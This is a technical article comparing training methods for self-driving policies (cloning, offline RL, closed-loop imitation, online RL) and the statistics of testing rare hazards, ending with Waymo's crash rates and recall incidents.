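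Even a small amount of human driving data may help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results for policies trained on different numbers of maps, with and without human recordings to guide them. With 100 maps and traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the at-fault collision rate was 28.9 per cent without recordings and 16.8 per cent with 30 minutes of them. Three hours helped less, giving a rate of 21.8 per cent. Increasing the number of maps to 10,000 made a much bigger difference, lowering the rate to 3.2 per cent without any recordings.

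## Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of closed-loop practice

Online RL gives the policy a reward and also has it practise in states that its own driving brings about. If the policy then crashes less often than a cloned one, either change could be the reason. DAgger's theorem suggests that practice with corrections would remove much of the drift even without a reward, whereas calling the reward a safety fallback assumes that the reward caused the improvement.

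Developers can make either change without the other, which gives four kinds of training:

| | Trains on recorded states | Trains on states the policy reaches itself |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from examples | Behaviour cloning | Closed-loop imitation, such as DAgger |
| Learns from a reward | Offline RL | Online RL, such as PPO in a simulator |

Few published systems fit into just one cell. Yang and colleagues point out that most systems with a teacher also use a reward, and that the teacher mainly keeps the RL updates stable.

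### A reward without practice

Offline RL uses recordings and a reward but no practice, and its main difficulty is that the critic overestimates actions nobody tried. Suppose ten actions are possible at some moment. The recorded one is worth 5 points, which the critic estimates correctly. The other nine are worth 4 points each, but the critic's estimates for them are off by up to 3 points in either direction. At least one of the nine will almost certainly have an estimate above 5, so the policy will prefer an untried action to the recorded one. In online RL, the car would try that action and earn 4 points, and the result would correct the critic's estimate. In offline RL, the error goes uncorrected and spreads to the critic's estimates for earlier moments.

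Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method from 2020, makes the critic pessimistic about untried actions. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

The first term is close to the highest estimate for any action in the state, and the second is the estimate for the recorded action. If the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has 7, the penalty is 2.13α. Lowering the untried action's estimate to 3 cuts the penalty to 0.13α.

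In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared CQL with cloning on Waymo's public recordings. Both policies used the same kind of network and received exact positions. CQL's reward favoured following the route, and penalised discomfort and a time to collision with the vehicle ahead of less than 2.5 seconds. In 1,000 new scenarios, the cloned policy succeeded in 17.3 per cent and collided in 31.1 per cent. The CQL policy succeeded in 54.4 per cent and collided in 4.1 per cent.

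A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, but the cloned policy drove poorly, and in one dense traffic scene it went in circles. In V-Max, which also used Waymo's data, cloning alone finished 79.4 per cent of scenarios without a failure, though the two studies define success differently. The CQL policy neither crashed nor succeeded in roughly four runs out of ten, so its collision rate may be low partly because it didn't get very far.

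Offline RL can plausibly help with drift. A critic can learn from the small corrections in human driving that positions nearer the route have higher value, whereas cloning copies both the wandering and the corrections. Offline RL is less likely to help with rare hazards. Careful drivers seldom let the time to collision fall below 2.5 seconds, so the safety penalty seldom applies. CQL also lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, such as a hard swerve in a situation where no recorded driver made one.

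### An RL-trained teacher for camera policies

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, September 2026) tested the opposite combination. Its camera policy, the student, practised in closed loop but never received a reward. Instead, a teacher trained by RL corrected it.

The teacher is a privileged planner that learned with PPO in PufferDrive, a simulator that draws no images. Its reward pays for progress along the route while the car keeps to a lane, and subtracts points for collisions and road departures. A penalty does not end the run, so the teacher also learns how to get out of trouble. The student, already trained by cloning, then goes through three steps repeatedly:

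1. It drives 32 scenes of 20 seconds each in AlpaSim, from rendered camera images.
2. The system copies each state the student reached into the teacher's simulator, and the teacher drives on from there.
3. The student trains to plan the path the teacher took, using its 512 most recent drives.

DriveZero's student also learned from an RL teacher, but only at moments from recorded drives.

To compare this with direct RL, Da Col and colleagues ran a controlled study in PufferDrive, where direct RL is cheap enough to run until it stops improving. Both methods started from the same cloned student, and student and teacher received the same exact positions. OPTED reached 95 per cent of the teacher's score after 6,800 simulated drives. Direct RL needed 6.2 million, about 900 times as many. The final results were:

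| Policy | Scene score (out of 100) | Kilometres per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned student | 68.2 | 0.25 |
| RL-trained teacher | 93.3 | 3.17 |
| Student after OPTED | 93.0 | 2.86 |
| Student after direct RL | 93.9 | 3.47 |

An infraction here is an at-fault collision or a road departure. Direct RL eventually drove about a fifth farther between infractions than OPTED, and it also surpassed the teacher. A policy trained on the reward can keep improving past the teacher's level, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a student that copies the teacher.

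The figure of 6,800 drives also excludes the teacher's training, which took 22 million drives. OPTED therefore still relies on a huge amount of trial and error, but does it where each drive takes very little computing time. The teacher's main training took about a day on one consumer graphics card. A machine with eight much more powerful cards needed 524 seconds for 32 drives with camera images. At that speed, 6,800 drives would take about 31 hours, and 6.2 million would take more than three years.

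### How collisions and scores rose together

Da Col and colleagues then applied OPTED to two camera policies in AlpaSim: a version of TransFuser, and VaVAM, which builds on a video-generation model. A scene scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from the recorded path. Otherwise the score depends on progress. The table gives results on 441 scenes that the policies had not trained on.

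| Policy and further training | Scene score | Kilometres per infraction | Scenes with an at-fault collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, none | 26.5 | 0.23 | 10.2 |
| TransFuser, more cloning | 12.8 | 0.24 | 26.0 |
| TransFuser, RoaD-recovery | 32.9 | 0.42 | 17.1 |
| TransFuser, OPTED | 41.8 | 0.43 | 23.4 |
| VaVAM, none | 3.9 | 0.08 | 18.6 |
| VaVAM, more cloning | 25.2 | 0.18 | 12.8 |
| VaVAM, RoaD-recovery | 30.7 | 0.22 | 11.0 |
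| VaVAM, OPTED | 37.1 | 0.25 | 13.5 |

With OPTED, TransFuser's score rose by more than half while its collision rate more than doubled. Both can happen because each drive counts only up to its first failure, so a car that leaves the road early has less distance in which to collide. Suppose, using made-up distances, that a policy has an at-fault collision every 2 km. If its drives last 200 metres on average, 100 drives cover 20 km and produce 10 collisions. If training keeps the car on the road for longer and the average rises to 460 metres, 100 drives cover 46 km and produce 23 collisions. The collision rate per kilometre is the same, and many more drives reach the end.

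That is roughly what happened to TransFuser. OPTED nearly halved its road departures, but the distance between collisions stayed about the same, and avoiding collisions matters most for a safety fallback.

RoaD, which Garcia-Cobo and colleagues published in December 2025, needs neither a reward nor a teacher. The policy samples several plans at each step, drives the one closest to the human's recorded path, and trains on the result. TransFuser and VaVAM produce only one plan at a time, so Da Col and colleagues could use only RoaD's recovery mode. When the plan strays more than three metres from the recorded path, this mode bends the plan back towards it over the next two seconds, and the policy trains on the bent version.

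Even this cut-down version of RoaD matched OPTED in distance per infraction for TransFuser (0.42 km against 0.43 km), and the difference for VaVAM was within the variation between training runs. The RL teacher did better on the scene score, which also counts progress and straying from the path. Da Col and colleagues attribute that advantage partly to RoaD-recovery's targets, which come from hand-written rules and are sometimes unsafe.

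Closed-loop practice also explains only part of VaVAM's rise from 3.9 to 37.1. More cloning on rendered images of the training scenes accounts for 21 of the 33 points, probably because VaVAM had to adapt to the simulator's images and faster roads. Limiting the combined braking and cornering force in the controller then raised the score from 37.1 to 50.6 without any further training. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, and at motorway speed it planned paths that the default controller could follow only by swerving.

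### Practice with a hand-written teacher

OPTED's student trains without a reward, but its teacher learned to drive through RL. A teacher that follows hand-written rules gives a cleaner test of closed-loop practice alone. Zhong and colleagues used such a teacher, and no reward at any stage, when they trained SimLingo further with a method they call RoG-DAgger.

The teacher adapts PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that produced SimLingo's original demonstrations. PDM-Lite usually responds to an expected collision by braking along its planned path. Zhong and colleagues simulated its responses in the moments before SimLingo's crashes and found that about 30 per cent would still have ended in a collision. Their version also tries shifting the path sideways and slowing down at junctions, and keeps the options that avoid the crash. In some training drives, it takes over just before a crash becomes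 unavoidable, when braking is no longer enough but a different path can still prevent it. The teacher ignores road users outside the student's view, because the student can't learn to react to something it can't see.

| Test | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, success (%) | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, success on ordinary routes (%) | 79.3 | 80.0 |
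| Fail2Drive, success on changed routes (%) | 55.0 | 66.0 |

On Fail2Drive, success hardly changed on ordinary routes but rose by 11 points on routes with an unfamiliar change. This is surprising, because practice should help mainly with drift. On the blocked road, the new policy slowed down and stopped, although its training routes had no fully blocked road. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it learned a general habit of slowing down for obstacles. Its training included many examples of this, because SimLingo repeatedly drove into trouble and the teacher showed what to do.

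Practice alone was not enough, however. With the ordinary PDM-Lite as teacher and simpler rules for taking over, success on Bench2Drive was 66.7 per cent, no better than before. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) warns that corrections for states a policy reaches itself can be noisy, and here their quality decided whether practice helped. PDM-Lite gave no improvement even though it drives better than the other teacher, with 92.3 per cent success against 81.8. Two of Da Col and colleagues' RL teachers likewise scored higher than the one they chose but produced students that drove less far between infractions, partly because those teachers relied on a memory of earlier moments that the student didn't have.

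TakeVLA, another method that starts from SimLingo, combines expert takeovers with RL in reconstructions of the failures. Its success rate on Bench2Drive is 73.7 per cent, almost the same as RoG-DAgger's 73.5. The reward brought no visible advantage on this test, though the methods also differ in other ways.

### Lao Siji and the rule behind the lead vehicle

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used no RL in *Lao Siji*, and their policy came third in NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car in front but cannot turn at junctions. They first trained about 5 per cent of its parameters on human driving logs. The policy then drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled the states the policy reached with a path back to the right part of the lane. A rule-based layer controlled the speed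 throughout.

The table counts the scenes that scored zero in a test of 433, averaged over three training runs for the second row.

| Version | Left the road or route | Front collision | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human logs only | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| Also trained on its own states | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| The same, without the lead-vehicle limit | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Practice removed most of the steering failures but none of the front collisions. A rule prevents front collisions by limiting the car's speed behind a lead vehicle, using openpilot's own estimate of where that vehicle is. Without the rule, front collisions rose fivefold, and the policy did worse overall than the version trained without practice.

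Practice might still teach braking. The map program gave the policy no instruction to slow down, so the policy had no chance to learn it, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether it could. They examined the timing of 35 front collisions from the three runs, and in 31 the policy was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. In log replay, a car that arrives early can meet vehicles that the human had let pass.

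In November 2026 the same group examined junctions more closely in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The share of AlpaSim turns that their openpilot-based policy completed rose from 19 per cent to 51 per cent after training on logs, and to 76 per cent after closed-loop training. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own states lowered results by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The group then tried perturbed demonstrations, pushing the car off its line at junctions and labelling the way back. The policy recovered from the pushes in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for a control. But it got no better at undisturbed turns, and on HUGSIM its completion rate for them was 17 percentage points lower.

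States that a developer picks are therefore a poor substitute for states the policy reaches through its own mistakes, at least in this late stage of training. Perturbed examples did help earlier in training, and without them Lao Siji's average score fell by 6 points out of 100. The control, which trained for just as long on the old data, showed that the extra training explained most of the apparent gain from a later variant. Any study that credits an improvement to a new reward or a new kind of data needs a similar control.

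### Demonstrations of hazards that never happened

None of the four cells specifies which hazards occur in training. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) changed the hazards but otherwise trained by ordinary imitation, without a reward or closed-loop practice.

One study used reconstructions of recorded streets and moved one of the recorded vehicles onto a collision course with the camera car. A path-planning program then generated a swerve or stop that would avoid the crash, and this manoeuvre served as the demonstration. The study fine-tuned two camera-based policies on 100 generated scenes and 100 real ones. It tested them on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts obstacles and vehicles in the car's way, with 2,000 runs per policy.

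| Policy | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive with nine extra paths, not retrained | 57.0 |
| SparseDrive with the extra paths, retrained | 28.2 |
| UniAD, original | 66.7 |
| UniAD, retrained | 65.2 |

SparseDrive plans around a fixed list of 18 typical paths, so Theocharous and colleagues added nine from the avoidance manoeuvres. Adding the paths alone made performance slightly worse. Adding both the paths and the new demonstrations nearly halved the collision rate, and collisions with stationary obstacles fell from 56.3 to 19.7 per cent.

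UniAD hardly improved in closed loop. In an open-loop test on 20 new generated scenes, however, the share of its plans that led to a collision within three seconds fell from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that SparseDrive's extra paths explain the difference between the two models. A lack of closed-loop practice may also have contributed, since a car's state halfway through a swerve depends on how it began the swerve.

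The SparseDrive figure is probably somewhat too high. Theocharous and colleagues kept the version from the second round of training because closed-loop results got worse after that, and they did not compare it with a policy retrained for as long on real scenes alone. The generated hazards also resemble the tested ones, since both are largely vehicles crossing the car's path or blocking it. But the experiment shows that hazards in the simulator can produce some of the improvement that seems to come from a reward. TerraZero also had a reward, and its developers credited its good InterPlan results to the hazards in its simulator.

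### Direct RL on camera policies

The obvious next step is to compare a camera policy before and after online RL on the same scenes. RAD comes close to this, but it introduced the reward and closed-loop practice together, so its results don't separate their effects. Others can now try the comparison with NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, which runs a policy in AlpaSim, scores the completed drives and updates the policy from the scores. It supports one model so far, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. The example reward in NVIDIA's guide gives 1 point for progress, subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and adds a small penalty for distance from the recorded path.

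Neither the guide nor the AlpaGym repository gives scores from before and after training. NVIDIA describes the larger Alpamayo 2 Super as RL-trained but also gives no closed-loop results for it. AlpaGym makes the experiment possible, but these sources don't yet show the result.

Alpamayo 1.5 drives well by the standards of these tests. On Da Col and colleagues' 441 scenes, it scored 55.2, drove 0.92 km per infraction and had at-fault collisions in 4.8 per cent of scenes. It is also at least 28 times the size of their student models, was trained on far more data, and takes nearly a second to produce a plan. Its published recipe includes RL, but as Gao and colleagues note in their paper on turns, the rewards are computed on plans made from recorded states, so the model gets no closed-loop practice. Its results on turns resemble those of a policy that never practised. It completed 66 per cent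 of turns in AlpaSim, 42 per cent on HUGSIM and 28 per cent on a third benchmark, Odyssey.

Lim and colleagues did run online RL on their camera planner, AXE. At each step the reward was

$$r_t=RC_t\times LD_t-Cor_t-T_t$$

*RC* measures route completion and *LD* measures how well the car keeps to its line, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cor* increases as the car's distance from the route grows from one to four metres. *T* is 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or commits a similar violation, any of which also ends the run. Training took 30,894 drives and about 34.5 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. OPTED's two passes through its training scenes took about 3,300 drives and 17 hours. Lim and colleagues give no score for the planner before this stage, so their report doesn't show what the RL added.

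### What each cell can claim

None of these experiments fills all four cells with the same policy, scenes and hazards. Lu and colleagues' San Francisco experiment comes closest, filling three. On the hardest scenes, closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) reduced failures relative to cloning by about half as much as BC-SAC, which combines practice with a reward. At face value, practice and the reward each account for about half of BC-SAC's improvement, but results varied enough between training runs that the split could easily be 30/70 or 70/30.

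Behaviour cloning can do more than its reputation suggests, because it can teach some policies to respond correctly to a hazard if someone constructs both the hazard and a correct response. But it can teach a policy to correct drift only through the recoveries in the data.

The evidence on offline RL is thin. One comparison against a weak baseline suggests that a reward helps a policy make better use of ordinary recordings. It gives no reason to expect the policy to behave well in situations missing from the recordings, and the pessimism that makes CQL stable also discourages unusual manoeuvres.

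There is strong evidence that closed-loop imitation corrects drift. Lao Siji eliminated 40 of its 56 steering failures with no reward at any stage, so a similar improvement after online RL is not evidence that the reward acts as a fallback. RoG-DAgger extends the evidence to unfamiliar situations, but only slightly. Both, however, needed a hand-written teacher that could supply the right actions. OPTED instead used a teacher trained with a reward over 22 million drives, so its result shows only that the camera policy can be trained without a reward of its own.

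The distinctive advantage claimed for online RL is that it works without a teacher and can improve on one, as it did in Da Col and colleagues' controlled study. This matters most for hazards that nobody knows how to demonstrate, where the reward may be the only guide available. The policy can learn from that reward only if the hazard occurs in the simulator and the policy happens to try a response that works.

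## What tests can show about rare hazards

A policy that drives through 1,000 test scenes, each with an unusual hazard, without failing may still fail in about 3 of every 1,000 such scenes in the long run. Real hazards are too rare to supply many test scenes, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, which are also imperfect.

### The rule of three

If a policy fails each scene with probability *p*, and the scenes are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

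$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy passes all 1,000 test scenes, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a policy with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure in the 1,000 scenes raises the limit to 0.47 per cent.

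Small tests show much less. Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes cover 17 classes of change, or about six pairs per class. A policy that passed all six changed routes in a class could still fail on 39 per cent of such routes.

The scenes also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If a developer cuts 1,000 scenes from 50 drives, all the scenes from one drive share the same weather, streets and perhaps even lorry. In the worst case, the scenes from each drive pass or fail together, so the test has only 50 independent results and the limit rises to 5.8 per cent.

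### How many miles a road test needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

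Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first of those distances. It still considers this too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The fleet also drove those miles on many versions of the software. In October 2025 it was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that pace, a version in use for ten weeks covers 20 million miles. If it has no failures in that distance, the rule of three shows only that it fails less than once in 6.7 million miles.

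For a particular hazard, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. If a hazard turns up once in a million miles, 271 million miles contain about 271 encounters. Handling all of them safely would put the failure rate below 1.1 per cent. If it turns up once in 100 million miles, the fleet has probably encountered it two or three times. Even if its cars always failed, the fleet would have about a 1 in 15 chance of a clean record, because it might never have encountered the hazard.

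Reconstructing past crashes is quicker than waiting for new ones. Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who created the danger, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because a car that obeys red lights avoids causing a red-light crash without any skill in emergencies. But this method covers only the kinds of crashes that human drivers cause, so it would not reveal a mistake that no human driver makes.

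### Three ways a simulated hazard can mislead

The other cars in log replay are "completely indifferent to your actions", as Waymo puts it. These unreactive cars caused 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is, for instance when the policy uses a gap that the recorded driver happened to leave.

Developers can expose this problem by running the same hazard again with reactive traffic, preferably with two different models of how people drive. A collision that disappears when the car behind can brake was probably an artefact of replay. A policy that does well with only one of the traffic models has probably learned to rely on quirks of that model. Developers also need to check the models against recordings, for example by comparing how soon simulated and real drivers brake after the car ahead does.

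Testing a policy on scenarios from the same generator as its training set can limit its estimated failure rate only for scenarios that generator would create. Suppose a program creates cut-ins from the left, varying only the speed, the gap and the colour of the car. A policy trains on a million of these and then passes 1,000 new ones. The rule of three puts its failure rate on such cut-ins below 0.3 per cent, but the result gives no limit for a car that cuts in from the right or a trailer that swings across the lane. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, but more miles from the same generator would not extend the result to scenarios it cannot create.

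The way to test a policy on unfamiliar hazards is to keep an entire class of hazard out of training, as Fail2Drive does, or to have another team write the test scenarios. For the AlpaSim challenge, KE:SAI describes a test set of thousands of private scenes from ten countries, and each team gets the same fixed number of official attempts. This stops teams from memorising the scenes or adjusting their policies to them through repeated attempts, but it does not ensure that the scenes contain any hazard missing from the training data.

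A policy may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. It might brake for a real pile of hay and ignore a blurry reconstruction of it, or the reverse. Developers can check for this by rendering a moment of a recorded drive from the original camera position and comparing the policy's plans for the real and rendered images. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the plans comes from the rendering.

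That check works only on the recorded path, where reconstruction is most accurate. Checking other positions requires driving a real car along a displaced path through the same street, or putting a soft obstacle on a test track and comparing the car's behaviour with the simulation. Rendering can have a large effect on scores. VaVAM's score in AlpaSim rose from 3.9 to 25.2 after more behaviour cloning on rendered images, although that training taught it nothing specific about hazards.

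A later version of NAVSIM, called pseudo-simulation, depends heavily on these off-path images. It renders views from other positions, headings and speeds before the test begins, then gives more weight to those the policy is likely to reach. This tests recovery from drift with little computation, but an artefact in the off-path images would affect the part of the score that measures recovery.

Simulated tests can also miss slow planning, because the simulator can pause until the policy produces a plan. KE:SAI points out that a policy can score well on NAVSIM while taking too long to plan. The AlpaSim challenge therefore requires a new plan every 0.1 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels three metres in that time, but 30 metres if the plan takes a second.

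### Difficulty is not novelty

A scene's difficulty is how often drivers fail in it, and its novelty is how little the training data resemble it. Lu and colleagues based their difficulty score on one planner's failures, so if a developer added 10,000 examples of a scene to the training data, the scene would no longer be novel but its score would stay the same.

More sophisticated difficulty scores have the same limitation. KE:SAI is exploring item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a policy with ability θ passes a scene of difficulty *b* with probability

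$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A policy with an ability of 1 passes a scene of difficulty 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and a scene of difficulty 3 about 12 per cent of the time. The method estimates the difficulty, *b*, from which policies pass and which fail. A tight merge at rush hour and a plain brick wall across the road could both get an estimate of 3. The logs may contain thousands of tight merges, but policies still fail there because merging takes precise judgement. Stopping for a wall takes no skill, and they fail because they have never had to do it. To distinguish the two cases, a developer could add a few hundred examples of each to the training data and see which failures disappear.

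KE:SAI tries the method because a simple average hides choices about which scenes matter. Suppose policy A scores 90 on easy scenes and 40 on hard ones, while policy B scores 80 and 60. A has the higher average, 80 to 76, if four fifths of the scenes are easy, but B leads 70 to 65 if only half are.

### Why collision reductions cannot be ranked

It is tempting to compare methods by how much each reduced collisions, but the figures come from very different tests.

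| Comparison | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, BC-SAC against MGAIL, hardest 1% of scenes | 4.2 | 2.6 | 38 | 1.6 |
| Theocharous and colleagues, SparseDrive | 52.7 | 28.2 | 46 | 24.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, RAD-2 | 53.3 | 23.4 | 56 | 29.9 |
| Guillen-Perez, CQL against cloning | 31.1 | 4.1 | 87 | 27.0 |

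CQL ranks first in this list and BC-SAC last, largely because they were compared with different baselines. CQL was compared with Guillen-Perez's cloned policy, which was weak, while BC-SAC was compared with MGAIL, which had already been trained in closed loop. A policy that crashes in 2 per cent of scenes reduces crashes by 80 per cent if the baseline crashes in 10 per cent of scenes, but by only 33 per cent if the baseline crashes in 3 per cent.

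The events differ too. Lu and colleagues counted road departures as well as collisions, and their scenes lasted ten seconds. Theocharous and colleagues used a benchmark that puts something in the car's way in every run. Gao and colleagues chose clips partly because their baseline did badly on them. Ranking the methods would require running all of them on the same scenes, with the same traffic and the same definition of a failure.

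### Waymo's crash rates

Testing on public roads avoids the problems of simulators, because the traffic reacts and the images are real. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers all 271.3 million of the company's driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction (%) | Crashes avoided |
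|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 | 841 |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent fewer than expected, and those involving cyclists 86 per cent fewer.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police reports and mileage in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer on those outcomes than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash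 rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, used the same general approach.

The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 crashes would be a reduction of about 85 per cent.

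The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has checked the comparison independently. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction varied from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

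Rear-end crashes with injuries fell least, from an expected 169 to 88. A car that often braked for false alarms would have many of these crashes. Waymo's cars have about half as many as human drivers, which is some evidence that needless hard braking is not a serious problem in the complete system.

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars could handle the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument is convincing for common dangers, such as a driver who runs a red light, but weaker for rare ones, because they contribute so little to the total number of crashes. If one encounter in ten ended with an injury in the earlier example of a hazard that occurs once in a million miles, the hazard would account for 27 of the fleet's roughly 180 injury crashes, which is compatible with the published figures.

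### Floods, school buses and a power cut

Crash rates also omit mistakes that end without a collision. Companies describe some of these mistakes in the recall reports they file with NHTSA, and the explanations in Waymo's reports are the company's own.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. The report doesn't explain why the car continued, but it does show that the car detected the hazard and responded wrongly, as TransFuser++ did at the blocked road.

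The cause of the school-bus recall is clearer. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly but then drove past before the bus had finished its stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking the school bus, and the feature moved it on.

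Neither part was a problem alone, and school buses are a common sight. The fault appeared only when the prediction method changed, so the millions of miles that earlier versions had driven could not have revealed it.

Waymo validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. It said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

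At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. The car's uncertainty triggered a run-time fallback, which sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident but does not determine its probable cause.

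Remote help failed in another way on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

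A queue of this kind grows quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait half an hour.

The power cut also disabled cellular networks, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025). Waymo's explanation doesn't mention this, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for an answer and how many had lost their connection. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. A test that puts one car at one dark junction 1,000 times would miss both problems, because the junctions that day were not independent.

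### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both. Waymo does not specify which cause applied to which car.

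The remedy addressed both causes, and all the affected cars had it by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state also cited a car that tried to pass police officers while they were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

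A second recall that month followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November.

In a more serious case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. It was the start of the school day, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The collision remains unexplained, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have both opened investigations. Whether the car could have avoided the child depends partly on whether it should have slowed down before the child was visible, and RL struggles to learn that kind of caution from rare encounters.

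### Why fleet figures cannot isolate reinforcement learning

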